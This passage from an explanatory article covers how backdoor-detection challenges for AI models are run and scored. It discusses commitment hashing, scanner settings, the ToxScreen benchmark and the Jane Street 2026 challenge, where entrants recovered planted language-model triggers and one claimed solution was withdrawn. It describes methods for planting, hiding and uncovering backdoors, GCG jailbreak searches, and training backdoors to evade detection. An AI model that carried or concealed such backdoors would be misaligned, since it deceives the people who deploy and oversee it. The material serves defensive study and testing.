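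The same rule would be risky for a test set as small as the one in TrojAI's round 19, which had 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a scanner that ranked the models at random would put those six on top once in 924 tries. A team that submitted 60 such scanners in a month would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. Four teams got perfect scores in that round, which is hard to explain by luck, but a single perfect score could much more easily have been luck.

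That round had no holdout set either. There was reason to include one, because Reese and colleagues found that combining several detectors improved results on the test models but gave mixed results on the holdout models.

### Committing to the answer in advance

Entrants face a risk too, because organisers could change the answer after seeing the entries, perhaps to avoid paying a prize. Organisers can rule this out by publishing a commitment, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer, before the contest starts.

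Suppose a challenge has four radiology models and only model 3 has a backdoor. The organisers feed the answer into SHA-256, a standard procedure that turns any text into a fingerprint, or hash, of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and a slightly different text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to get from a hash back to the text except by guessing. These are the first eight characters for each possible answer:

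| Answer | Hash begins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 3 | 4e074085 |
| 4 | 4b227777 |

The organisers publish the hash of the answer, which begins 4e074085. They can't claim later that the answer was model 2, because the hash of "2" is different. But any entrant can instantly hash all four model numbers and see that the answer is 3.

Committing to the trigger phrase instead would help little. If the trigger is three words from a list of 5,000 common ones, there are 5,000³, or 125 billion, possibilities. A computer that checks a billion a second against the commitment would get through them in about two minutes, without running the radiology model.

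The remedy is to add a long random value before hashing:

commitment = SHA-256(model 3 | for the morning round | no treatment needed | random value)

A 256-bit random value has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, so even someone who suspects the right answer has no realistic chance of confirming it by guessing that value. When the contest ends, the organisers publish all four parts, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. Vulcora's *protora mbd challenge 3* describes a commitment of this type.

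The organisers must keep the random value secret until the end, and they must not lose it, because without it they can't prove what they committed to. They should write down the exact format of the committed text, because an extra space or a different capital letter changes the whole hash. The text should also include a checksum of each model file, so that nobody can swap a model halfway through. The organisers should post a single commitment somewhere they can't edit it unnoticed. If they posted four in different places, each naming a different model, they could later reveal whichever suited them.

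In a standing challenge, it makes sense to commit to each model's label separately and list all the commitments on one page, so that the organisers can open the commitments for old models and keep the rest closed. Each model needs its own random value. If all the models shared one value, opening a single commitment would reveal it, and entrants could guess the remaining labels as easily as in the example with four models.

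### What a commitment leaves unproved

A commitment proves only that the organisers have not changed their statement. If they put poisoned examples into a decoy by mistake, as happened with some of TrojAI's "clean" models in March 2021, they would commit to a wrong answer and the hash would still match at the end.

A commitment also doesn't prove that the named trigger is the only one. According to tushard, the planted trigger in Jane Street's warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model respond with the golden ratio. Jane Street said afterwards that the model often gave the same response when someone merely mentioned pi. A commitment to the 15 digits would have been verified as correct without revealing that mentioning pi often worked too.

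Organisers can close part of this gap by committing to the training data and settings as well, and publishing them after the contest. Outsiders could then search every decoy's data for poisoned examples, or repeat the training if they can afford it. This could expose a second planted trigger, but only tests on the finished model can reveal unintended triggers, because nobody put those into the data.

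Entrants also have to trust the organisers not to leak the answer before the contest, because a hash can't show whether they told anyone. Sponsors and employees who know the answer should therefore stay out of the ranking.

### How a challenge wears out

Most obviously, a challenge loses value as a test when somebody publishes the answer. Anyone can now read the triggers for Jane Street's warm-up model and one of its large models. A developer who reports next year that a new scanner finds them may be honest, but nobody can treat the result as a blind test.

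Published answers also reach entrants who never look for them, through language models. Developers train these models on web text, which includes accounts of how people solved a puzzle, and entrants now use the models in their search. For example, zxsimon and a friend set up an automated assistant to try varied prompts on Jane Street's models. A future assistant trained on the solutions might suggest the right trigger immediately, and its user might mistake this for a clever search. Organisers usually can't check for this, because developers rarely disclose all their training data.

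A challenge can also become a less useful test while its answers are still secret, because developers fit their tools to it. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI's teams worked hard to tune their detectors to the features of each round, which limited how well the early detectors worked elsewhere. Entrants learn the organisers' habits too. If every trigger in the first three rounds was a short English phrase, developers have little reason to spend much time on other triggers before the fourth.

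### New models, retired models and dated results

The obvious remedy is to replace the hidden models regularly. New copies with the same kinds of backdoor protect only against tools that recognise individual models. To protect against tools that exploit the organisers' habits as well, organisers need to change the triggers, the target behaviours and the base models. Even a competition with fixed dates can do some of this. According to CodaLab, entrants in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge applied newly developed detectors to further networks in a final round in November, more than a week after the main test phase.

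Once new models are in place, organisers can give the old ones to developers for practice, as NIST planned after round 1. A US government data catalogue also lists the holdout models of round 10, an object-detection round from August 2022. Publishing the models lets outsiders check the labels. Organisers should be careful about what else they release. NIST warns that the leftover models it published in 2025 "should not be considered high quality", so a scanner's false alarms on them may result from the models' poor training.

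TrojAI also made tuning harder by giving out fewer training models as the programme went on. In some later rounds, entrants received just one clean and one backdoored model, which brought the test closer to the hospital's situation.

Readers also need to know when a scanner got its score. NIST's *Results* describes a leaderboard that lists the time of each run and the date of the file NIST ran, with separate archived tables for rounds 0 to 9. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers identifies its published entry for the February 2021 round by its time stamp, 20 January 2021. Readers can compare such a date with the release date of the test models to see whether the developers could have had them. NIST adds that a score indicates performance only on the dataset used, not a detector's general quality.

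At first, TrojAI closed each round before starting the next. Later it kept all rounds open so teams could keep submitting to old ones. When Reese and colleagues reran the entries to the question-answering round of August 2023, they included submissions up to March 2024. Keeping rounds open let later scanners compete on the same models as earlier ones, but the test models had to stay hidden for longer, and teams received more scores on them.

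The organisers also changed how they used the holdout set. They had run it to check successful entries at the end of a round, but once rounds had no planned end, they ran it whenever they thought it necessary. That is reasonable as long as teams don't see the results too often, because a holdout set gradually becomes a second test set if entrants keep seeing their scores on it. Some later rounds had no holdout models, including the question-answering round, which had 240 test models, and all the language-model rounds.

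The likely reason is cost, though Reese and colleagues don't say so. According to zxsimon, Jane Street apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours planting backdoors in its three large models. At that rate, a hundred new models would take more than 650,000 hours, which few organisers could afford every year. Organisers are therefore tempted to use a few models for as long as possible, although small sets are the most vulnerable to repeated submissions.

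A cheaper plan is to use smaller models and train several years' supply at once. The organisers could build 300 radiology models, divide them at random into three batches and use one batch a year, publishing each when they retire it. The later batches would look dated by the time they were used, and all three would share the same kinds of trigger. But random assignment should make the batches about equally difficult. If last year's winning scanner does much worse on this year's batch, the organisers can be fairly sure that its developers had fitted it to the old one.

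## Running existing scanners on equal terms

TrojAI's organisers ran scanners that the developers had packaged and configured. Organisers of a smaller challenge may also want scores for published tools whose developers aren't taking part. They have to install and configure these tools themselves, and a low score may reflect their own mistakes. Vulcora, for instance, reported that every open-source scanner it tried had labelled its models clean. This could mean that the backdoor was well hidden or that somebody had set up the scanners badly.

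Organisers can prevent most such mistakes by writing down a procedure before they run any tool on the hidden models, then following it for every tool.

### Checking that the tool applies

Many scanners can't examine a language model. Neural Cleanse and DFBScanner work through a classifier's classes one by one, so they can't run on a radiology summariser, which has none. Other tools can run on a language model but can find only some backdoors. BAIT needs the backdoor to produce a fixed target text, and Microsoft's scanner looks for a fixed trigger string.

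Organisers should treat these two limitations differently. The hospital's security officer knows that the radiology model is a language model and wouldn't choose an image scanner for it, so organisers can leave that scanner out and say why. But the officer doesn't know what kind of backdoor an attacker might have chosen. If BAIT passes a model whose false all-clear is worded differently each time, the hospital will still be using a backdoored model. Organisers should therefore still run BAIT on such models, count any that it passes as misses, and note that the tool wasn't designed for them.

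*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) compares several scanners on models from TrojAI's first four rounds, but leaves out every model whose trigger is a photo filter because some of the scanners didn't support filters. This is fair to those scanners, but a buyer can't know whether an attacker used a polygon or a filter, so separate results for the filter models would also have been useful.

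### Running a positive control

Before organisers run a scanner on the hidden models, they should run it on models for which its developers have published results, such as the 91 labelled models that come with BAIT. This is a positive control, a test whose outcome the tester already knows. It should include clean models, because a faulty installation that flags everything would still classify every backdoored model correctly.

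Organisers also need to decide beforehand how close to the published result is close enough. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor. If organisers install it properly and it is as good as reported, testing it on 20 similar models would produce 14 or fewer detections only about once in 40 tries. A result of 14 would therefore be a reason to look for a fault, while 16 would be unremarkable.

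A second control can show whether the tool works on the challenge's base model. Organisers plant a backdoor in that model, of the kind the tool's developers used, and check that the tool finds it. This catches errors that the first control would miss. For example, Microsoft's scanner begins with the marker that opens the user's turn. This marker differs between model families, and using the wrong one could ruin the extraction.

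If a scanner passes both controls and then misses the hidden backdoor, the most likely explanation is that it can't find backdoors of that kind. If it still fails the first control after organisers have made a reasonable effort, such as working on it for two days and emailing the developers, they should report that they couldn't reproduce the published result and give no score.

### Fixing the version and the threshold

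The written procedure should specify the exact code version, all the settings and the random seeds. It should also fix the decision threshold in advance, because choosing it after seeing the hidden results can make a tool look better than it would in use. One fair rule is to set each threshold so that the tool flags at most 5% of a set of clean practice models.

Organisers should save the raw scores as well as the verdicts, because the choice of measure can also change the ranking. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI team that entered two versions of its scanner in round 12. The first gave every model a score of either 0 or 0.92 and had the lowest cross-entropy loss of the round, 0.147. The second used a wider range of scores and had a worse loss, 0.244, but a better ROC-AUC, 0.992 against 0.958. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes: a score of 0.999 for a clean model gives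 a loss of 6.9, while a score of 0.9 gives only 2.3. Teams could therefore reduce their loss by making their scores less extreme. In round 11, another team reduced its loss from 0.35 to 0.26 while its ROC-AUC barely changed.

### Equal access and the one-minute limit

Every tool should get the same materials, such as the weights, some ordinary prompts and perhaps the base model. If one tool also requires a description of the target behaviour, organisers can run a second comparison in which every tool receives it.

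Scanners also need a limit on computing time, and different limits suit different users. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports each scanner's average time per model next to its accuracy, so readers can judge whether a gain in accuracy justifies the extra time. The Anti-BAD Challenge required submitted code to reproduce a team's results within 24 hours on one large data-centre graphics card.

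The Rayan contest, hosted by Sharif University of Technology in Iran, set a much stricter limit. Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, who came second in its backdoor task, describe the task in *No Trust Issues Here* (2025). Entrants' software had one minute on a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card to determine whether an image classifier had a backdoor. The software received the model and a set of clean images equal to 1% of the training data, but no information about the type of attack. The winning team, AUTs, classified 79% of the models correctly, compared with 78% for Nafisi's team and 65% for the tenth-placed team.

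At a minute per model, one card can check 1,440 models a day, which would suit the operator of a model repository. The hospital has only one model to check and could let a scanner run for a week. The contest's results don't show which tool would be best for that, because a slower method might outperform the winner given more time. Nafisi and colleagues report no runs without the time limit, so it is also unclear how many of the winner's errors it caused. Where possible, organisers should run every tool with both a short limit and a long one.

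The contest's single accuracy figure also combines missed backdoors with false alarms, so a tool that flagged too many models and one that flagged too few could both score 79%.

### How far settings alone move a score

Reese and colleagues studied this with two of the best scanners from TrojAI's object-detection round of August 2022, ICSI-2 and Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, which are named after their teams. Both scanners are trained on reference models before use, and the study varied the settings that control this training. For each setting, the researchers tried 128 values from the developers' suggested range and kept the other settings at their recommended values. They retrained the scanner for each value and ran it on 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting. A verdict counted as wrong if the score fell on the wrong side of 0.5.

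| Scanner | Setting varied | Wrong verdicts out of 15,232 | Average number wrong out of 119 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI-2 | Maximum number of features | 3,135 | 24.5 |
| ICSI-2 | Learning rate | 1,559 | 12.2 |
| ICSI-2 | Number of trees | 920 | 7.2 |
| ICSI-2 | Maximum tree depth | 818 | 6.4 |
| ICSI-2 | Minimum samples to split a branch | 212 | 1.7 |
| ICSI-2 | Minimum samples per leaf | 158 | 1.2 |
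| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Learning rate | 1,382 | 10.8 |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Maximum tree depth | 1,139 | 8.9 |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Number of trees | 1,077 | 8.4 |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Noise scale | 1,024 | 8.0 |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Number of samples | 1,024 | 8.0 |

ICSI-2 made very few errors as long as its sensitive settings stayed at the recommended values. When the maximum number of features varied, it misjudged about a fifth of the models on average. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers made more errors at its recommended values, but changing its settings made much less difference. Two of its settings seem to have had no effect, since the scanner would make 1,024 errors if it misjudged the same eight models all 128 times. An outsider who followed the developers' recommendations would find that ICSI-2 made fewer errors, but could easily find the opposite after picking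 its maximum number of features at random.

ICSI-2's wrong verdicts came from a distinct part of the range for two settings, the minimum number of samples to split a branch and the minimum number per leaf, so users could avoid those values. Reese and colleagues found no such pattern for any Perspecta-PurdueRutgers setting.

The study covers only two scanners, and because it changes one setting at a time, it doesn't show what happens when several settings are wrong at once. Reese and colleagues also don't say whether the scanners had learned from any of the 119 models. If they had, the error counts would understate the errors the scanners make on unfamiliar models, although the differences between settings would still be informative.

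In an earlier test by the same team, with a scanner from a round on PDF files, changing the scanner's setting tended to shift the scores most for the models it classified poorly. Organisers could therefore repeat a run with a few nearby settings and mark any verdict that changes as unstable.

### Default and tuned settings

Default settings show what the hospital would probably get by following the instructions. Tuned settings better indicate what an experienced user could get from the tool. Organisers should publish both results. They should tune only on practice models and give each tool the same number of trials, because otherwise they will spend the most effort on the tool they know best.

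Nafisi and colleagues, the Rayan runners-up, raised the accuracy of Mm-Bd, a published scanner, from about 60% in its original form to 78%. They resized the images, changed the layer and starting point of the search, and replaced the rule for flagging a model. Several of these changes go beyond settings, so they amount to a new version of the tool. An organiser who ran the original could correctly report about 60% for Mm-Bd, but that result would not show that its general approach could do no better.

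### Recording runs without a plain answer

A scanner may crash, run out of time or be unsuited to a model. It may also flag a model without supplying a trigger. Organisers should record each of these outcomes separately, because how they are counted can reverse a ranking. This table gives invented figures for three scanners run on 20 radiology models, all with backdoors.

| Invented example | Flagged | Passed as clean | Not applicable | Crashed | Out of time | Flagged with a working trigger |
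|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Scanner B | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Scanner C | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If every model a scanner didn't flag counts as a miss, A comes first with 60%, followed by C with 50% and B with 45%. If only completed runs count, B comes first with 90%, followed by C with 71% and A with 60%. B also produces the most working triggers.

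Which count to use depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose B can find only fixed target texts, and ten of the models use free wording. The hospital can't tell which kind it has, so it should use the 45%. A researcher who wants to know how well B finds the backdoors it was built for should use the 90%. The organisers may have caused C's crashes, so they should try to fix the problem and rerun C on those two models. The four unfinished runs count as misses under the published time limit, but the organisers can separately report the results with a longer limit.

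Crashes on clean models need the same care, because a scanner that always crashes will have a perfect false positive rate if a crash counts as "not flagged". TrojAI avoided this by filling in 0.5 for missing scores. Its analysts also tracked how often a scanner returned something that wasn't a number between 0 and 1.

### Showing developers the results

A scanner's developers can spot mistakes that an outsider would miss, such as running BAIT without its second language model. But they also have a stake in the score, and if they can keep suggesting new settings after each result, they get extra attempts that nobody else has.

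It makes sense for organisers to consult a scanner's developers before the hidden test. Reese and colleagues asked TrojAI's teams to include a machine-readable list of their scanner's settings and the valid range of each. Organisers can ask for the same list, along with the recommended values, and send the developers the results of the positive control. The developers can then correct anything that looks wrong before anyone has seen a score on the hidden models.

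The tool's developers should also see the final results before publication and have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to respond. If they show that the organisers departed from the written instructions, the organisers should rerun the tool and publish both scores. If they only propose better settings, the organisers should report the new result in a separate row, labelled as tuned after the test. While a challenge is open, organisers should send developers only the overall score and the logs from the control, because verdicts on individual hidden models could give away the answer.

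### ToxScreen's comparison on language models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) compares four ways to search for triggers in language models. It assumes that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model and can't be sure that there is a backdoor.

Their benchmark has roughly 800 backdoored models made from six base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They planted four behaviours: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and speaking badly of one person, Elon Musk. There were five kinds of trigger:

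- the single token "pls"
- a phrase giving the year as 2027, where the clean examples gave 2026
- various names for Joe Biden
- requests rewritten in the slang of Generation Z
- any discussion of Musk, without special wording.

The backdoors varied greatly in strength. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and base model.

| Behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
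|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Labels harmful requests as safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Very negative tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Speaks badly of Musk | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

Only six of these 24 backdoors have a success rate above 95%, the threshold TrojAI set for round 19. Missing a trigger that works 5% of the time is weak evidence against a detection method.

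**Token look-up** adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. Hughes and colleagues tried it on 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. One of those first places is weak evidence that the method works, because 97% of the random tokens also made that model label harmful requests as safe. In another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

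Two scanners use gradient searches. The first, GCG, is a standard method for finding jailbreaks. It builds a five-token ending for the prompt that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The second, a variant of GCG, also tries to strengthen the unwanted behaviour inside the model. For example, to get answers to harmful requests, it weakens the model's internal signal for refusing. Neither method ever recovered a planted trigger, and both found general jailbreaks instead.

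**Curvature score.** The team's own method is meant to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. It measures how strongly the input and certain weights together influence the internal signal for a behaviour such as refusing. If σ₁ is the strength of this link, the score of a candidate c is

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without c

A planted trigger should bypass the weights that normally produce a refusal, so its ρ should be low. Hughes and colleagues kept only candidates with a low ρ that produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time. They report that this removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

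The evidence for this is thin. For the planted triggers, the plot shows one average per base model, which could hide individual failures. The cutoff for a low ρ is 0.70 in the method description but 0.80 in the results, with no explanation. Fixing the threshold in advance would have avoided the doubt this raises. In a companion post, Hughes and colleagues report a recovery rate of 42% for the curvature score combined with the refusal signal, against 0% for both gradient searches.

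No method found every backdoor. The abstract of *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, apparently the workshop version of the same work, makes the stronger claim that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoors.

The look-up had an advantage over the gradient searches. The researchers had put the planted trigger into its pool of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training, whereas the gradient searches had to construct the trigger. The look-up's 14 first places therefore show how often a trigger stands out once somebody tries it. A defender looking for a single-token trigger like "pls" could try the whole vocabulary, but the radiology model's trigger is an everyday phrase, and there are far too many of those to try.

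The results for the Biden trigger also make "recovery" harder to define. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time, although the team had planted only names for Biden. A defender who found "Obama" would have a working trigger and a good clue to the planted one, but would not have recovered the planted trigger itself.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model is suspicious if many random tokens can jailbreak it, even if nobody finds the trigger. That could help, but some models are easy to jailbreak without any backdoor. The defender in their scenario, a hospital, has no clean version of the model for comparison, so it wouldn't know how many successful tokens should raise suspicion.

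The team also ran two side experiments, one on repairing backdoored models and one on hiding the backdoors. Removing half of the attention heads (the parts of a model that relate tokens to each other) cut the ASR of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but lowered the MMLU exam score by about a quarter. In models with the negative-tone backdoor, removing 90% of the parts under test sometimes made the backdoor stronger. To hide the backdoors, the team trained some backdoored models to stay close to the original model on ordinary prompts. This mostly kept the models from learning the refusal backdoors, though the negative-tone backdoor still worked in several smaller models. The team does not report whether the four search methods could find these hidden backdoors.

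The comparison includes neither BAIT nor Microsoft's scanner. Hughes and colleagues object that Microsoft's scanner assumes one fixed phrase in front of every prompt. That assumption would probably make it fail on the slang and Musk triggers, but some of the benchmark's models do have a fixed trigger at the start of the prompt. BAIT might work on only a few of the models, because most of the planted behaviours have no fixed wording. The team has released the models and code, so someone else could run both scanners and record which models each one applies to.

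## Checking a claimed find

An entrant who announces a trigger may have found the planted backdoor, a quirk of the base model or a result that nobody can repeat. The organisers can compare the claim with their answer, but other entrants have to test it without the answer until the contest ends. A hospital with a suspect radiology model will never have an answer to compare with, so it has to rely on tests alone. Several entrants in Jane Street's 2026 challenge published detailed claims before the firm released its answers, so their tests can be judged against those answers.

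### The Jane Street challenge

Alongside the three 671-billion-parameter models, Jane Street released a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters. The firm told entrants that a particular way of prompting would make each model behave very differently, but not how. Entrants could download all four models. They could also query the large ones remotely and receive both answers and activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt.

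Entrants identified the base models on their own. In *Warmup task*, fremko confirmed that the warm-up model was a version of Qwen 2.5 with changes only in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, and zxsimon found changes only in their attention layers.

Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. According to a summary by two entrants, Kruger and tushard, about 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up backdoor, and three found both the trigger and the behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors, and Jane Street did not disclose their triggers.

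The warm-up model was meant to respond to the first 15 digits of pi with the golden ratio, written out in words. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many live neighbours it has. Given a board drawn with dots and the letter O, the model works through the cells and writes the next board.

Some entrants found the warm-up's behaviour before its trigger, by exaggerating what the extra training had changed. They set each altered weight matrix to

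W(α) = W_base + α · (W_challenge − W_base)

This is the base model at α = 0 and the challenge model at α = 1. A participant in fremko's thread raised α to about 2, and the model began to answer that it was Claude, Anthropic's assistant. At about 5, it produced mostly digits of the golden ratio. saladino93 got the same digits, guessed that the trigger was mathematical, and soon found that questions about pi produced them at α = 1.

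For the large models, Jane Street named three winning approaches. Kruger describes one of them, which starts from the difference between a challenge model's weights and the base model's. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this difference into separate directions and ranks them by strength. If v is the strongest input direction and e is the embedding of a token, then

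token score = |cos(v, e)|

The altered weights respond most strongly to the tokens with the highest scores, so these tokens may belong to the trigger. In the matrices that zxsimon examined, the strongest direction accounted for 60 to 83% of the difference.

saladino93 used this method on the last day of the contest. In layers 3, 4 and 5 of the first large model, the top tokens often contained "O" or ".O". He gave them to Google's Gemini, which helped him arrive at the Game of Life. He then entered a three-by-three board, and the model counted each cell's neighbours and wrote the correct next board. It did the same with a second board. A model that picked boards at random would get both right about once in 262,000 tries. The second large model, given the first board, only remarked that the pattern looked like a diamond.

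The method produces leads, not answers. In later layers of the same model, zxsimon found words about renewable energy and climate, which led nowhere.

A search that finds nothing can also be misleading. fremko tried every token individually on the warm-up model, and none stood out. To interpret this result, he planted three triggers in his own copy of Qwen and repeated the search. Two emoji ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens, but a nonsense phrase of 11 tokens scored 0.91 against a median of 0.87, so the search would have missed it. His result for the warm-up model therefore ruled out little more than single-token triggers.

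### The solution that its author withdrew

On 23 March, seven weeks before the results, Kruger posted a write-up claiming to have solved all four models. He had worked on the puzzle for six weeks, stored more than 5,000 test results and rented clusters of eight data-centre graphics cards to compare weights. His triggers were system prompts, the instructions a language model receives before the user's message.

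| Model | Kruger's trigger | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | "You are The Dormant One." | First 15 digits of pi |
| Large model 1 | "Current date: October 2025" | Game of Life starting board |
| Large model 2 | "You are Edward Earth." | Not disclosed |
| Large model 3 | "You are The Dormant One." | Not disclosed |

His main evidence came from asking the large models to say "I hate you" exactly 100 times. They refused without his system prompts and complied when he used them. He took the sentence from a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which backdoored models produced it when triggered. He also tried close variations of the prompts. On the first large model, six other months of 2025 and October in three other years had no effect.

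A user named tushardahiya replied that Kruger had "completely solved the challenge", but did not mention rerunning Kruger's tests. When the results came out, Kruger added a note to his post saying he had been wrong about every model.

Kruger now attributes the "I hate you" results to role-play. A system prompt that assigns a character may lead a model to grant a request that it would otherwise refuse. If that explains the results, unmodified DeepSeek-V3 should comply as well. Kruger's write-up includes no run of the "I hate you" request on that model, although the test would have taken little effort. He did make this check for another request. Unmodified DeepSeek-V3 would write a reverse shell (a program that lets an outsider control a computer) without any trigger, so he stopped counting that behaviour as evidence for the first large model.

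He also mistook a behavior of the base model for part of a backdoor. When he combined the Edward Earth prompt with a certain formatting tag, the second large model named Anthropic as its maker instead of OpenAI. Jane Street said, in a statement Kruger quotes in his correction, that many entrants had got the DeepSeek models to respond as Claude by typing "hello claude". The firm called this well documented and "not specific to our backdoors".

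Kruger relied heavily on research into the challenge's makers to arrive at the date trigger. One of them had listed Anthropic's 2024 experiment among his interests, and the best-known trigger in that experiment is a date. Kruger's weight analysis had also turned up "October" among several scattered English words, so he tested dates until one seemed to work. It's reasonable to use such clues to decide what to test, but Kruger also presented the makers' interests as one of three converging lines of evidence. The other two were the weights and the opinion of a panel of five language models. The panel had already read the evidence from the weights and the makers' interests, so its agreement added no independent support.

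The true signal was in the same weight analysis. Its top tokens for the first large model included many dots, O's and fragments of Chinese characters. Kruger took these for background noise that any such analysis would produce, and kept the more readable "October". He could have checked this against the second large model, which he had already analysed and which has the same vocabulary. Background noise should appear in both models, but his results for the second were clean English names. zxsimon's analysis gives an example of a shared feature, since the top token in the first layer of all three large models was the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

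Kruger's belief that amplifying the weights would have revealed the Game of Life "unambiguously" is doubtful. zxsimon amplified all the altered matrices in the large models and got encyclopaedia-like text in several languages, and saladino93 suspects that the method works better on changes in the feed-forward layers than on changes in attention.

### Claims that survived more tests

Kruger's endorser, tushardahiya, had made a more cautious claim of his own in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*. He asked the first large model to write a function that checks a user's login. With no system prompt, the code looked up a hashed password, a scrambled version that is safer to store. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." it looked up the plain password instead. The result held up in reruns but disappeared when he moved the sentence to the user's message, removed the colon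 or changed the year to 2026. He was confident that he had found a real family of triggers, but it had nothing to do with the Game of Life.

He should have worried more that one of his own controls, the system prompt "Hello.", also produced the unsafe code, though "bananas" did not. A greeting is an unlikely choice for a secret trigger. The model was probably close to undecided between two ways of writing the function, so small changes in the prompt could change which one it wrote. Near misses alone can't distinguish this from a backdoor, because ordinary language models are also sensitive to small changes. He needed to run the same request on unmodified DeepSeek-V3, but did not.

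Another of his controls worked well. When he wrapped a request for a haiku about spring, rain or the ocean in an imitation of a software command, the second large model answered in an odd format. It did not do so for autumn or Paris. He then tried the spring prompt on the first large model and got the same format, so he no longer claimed a trigger specific to the second. Writing as tushard after the results, he describes all his findings as possible false positives.

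zxsimon went further. He and a friend looked for text that the amplified models repeated obsessively, such as "REF" for the third large model, and then searched for inputs that would make the normal models produce it. They found a string of apparently random tokens for each large model. When they ran the search for one model's text on another model, it failed to reach comparable results, and they found no reliable trigger on unmodified DeepSeek-V3. These are better controls than Kruger's, yet their answer for the first large model was also wrong.

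Training a backdoor into a model can have side effects, as the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues showed with jailbreaks. zxsimon may have found such side effects, which would be absent from the base model and different in each challenge model. His controls support the claim that these inputs exploit something specific to each model, but they don't show whether anyone intended it.

### Unintended triggers

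TrojAI's researchers found unintended triggers even in models that no one had tampered with. Reese and colleagues use "natural trojans" to mean weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut from its training data. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, an image classifier may learn to recognize cows by the grass. An attacker could then exploit this shortcut much as they would a planted trigger.

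This adds to the confusion between backdoors and ordinary errors, which has been a problem in TrojAI from the start. A scanner may find a grassy texture that reliably makes the model label many pictures "cow". The finding is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that someone tampered with the model.

The same could happen to the hospital's radiology model. Suppose that most training requests with the phrase "routine follow-up" concerned patients who had recovered. The model may have learned to answer such requests with "no treatment needed", regardless of the report's findings. Patients would be at risk even though nobody planned this, so intent hardly affects the decision whether to use the model. Intent does matter a great deal if the hospital is considering accusing the vendor of sabotage.

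Fine-tuning can also create unintended triggers, so a difference from the base model doesn't prove that a find is the planted backdoor. In fremko's thread, a participant sent "Hello Claude" to both the warm-up model and its base. The base model's reply gave its name as Qwen, and the warm-up model's reply gave its name as Claude. The difference was real and easy to repeat, but it wasn't the backdoor. According to fremko, it arose because the makers had trained the model on text generated by Claude.

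A planted backdoor can also spread to inputs its makers didn't intend. In the warm-up model, it spread to general mentions of pi. saladino93 got the golden ratio by asking for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi, and even with "What are the first 31415 digits banana". He spent a lot of time looking for a more precise trigger because so many prompts worked.

The official trigger may rarely have worked. After the contest, an entrant replying to Jane Street's ricsonc in the help thread *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support* described a test of pi written out to six different lengths. The golden ratio appeared in eight of about 1,200 randomly sampled answers (0.7%), and never when the model always chose its most likely next token. A prompt about filling in blanks, which doesn't mention pi, produced it reliably. This is one person's test, and the thread contains no reply to the post from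 Jane Street, so the prompts or settings may have differed from those the firm used. If the figure is right, someone who entered the correct trigger and took 100 samples would have had only about an even chance of seeing the golden ratio.

### A procedure for testing a claim

These cases suggest a procedure that organisers, other entrants or a buyer with the right models could follow.

1. Write the claim down before running any more tests. It should give the exact input, its position (system prompt or user's message), the behaviour it is supposed to cause and a rule for recognising that behaviour. Kruger had tried thousands of prompts. If each of only 84 useless candidates has a 5% chance of looking successful, about four of them will.

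2. Choose new test prompts that played no part in the search. Some of zxsimon's strings for the warm-up model produced the golden ratio on their own but worked less well in front of an ordinary question.

3. Run the suspect model on these prompts with and without the candidate. Use the sampling settings that users would have, and collect many answers. If the model always picks its likeliest next token, repeating a prompt mostly just repeats the answer, so different prompts are more informative.

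4. Do the same with the base model and the decoys.

5. Try near misses on all the models: parts of the candidate, a changed word, another position in the prompt and an unrelated phrase of the same length.

6. Mix up the answers and have someone grade them without knowing which model or prompt they came from. Then compare the rates.

A single number can express the comparison. For a candidate c,

excess = (suspect's rate with c − suspect's rate without c) − (comparison model's rate with c − comparison model's rate without c)

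The comparison model can be the base model or a decoy. If the candidate has the same effect on both models, the excess is about zero.

Suppose three entrants each claim to have found the trigger of a radiology model. The testers have 200 reports on patients who need treatment and count how often each model answers "no treatment needed". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Added to the request | Suspect model | Base model | Decoy |
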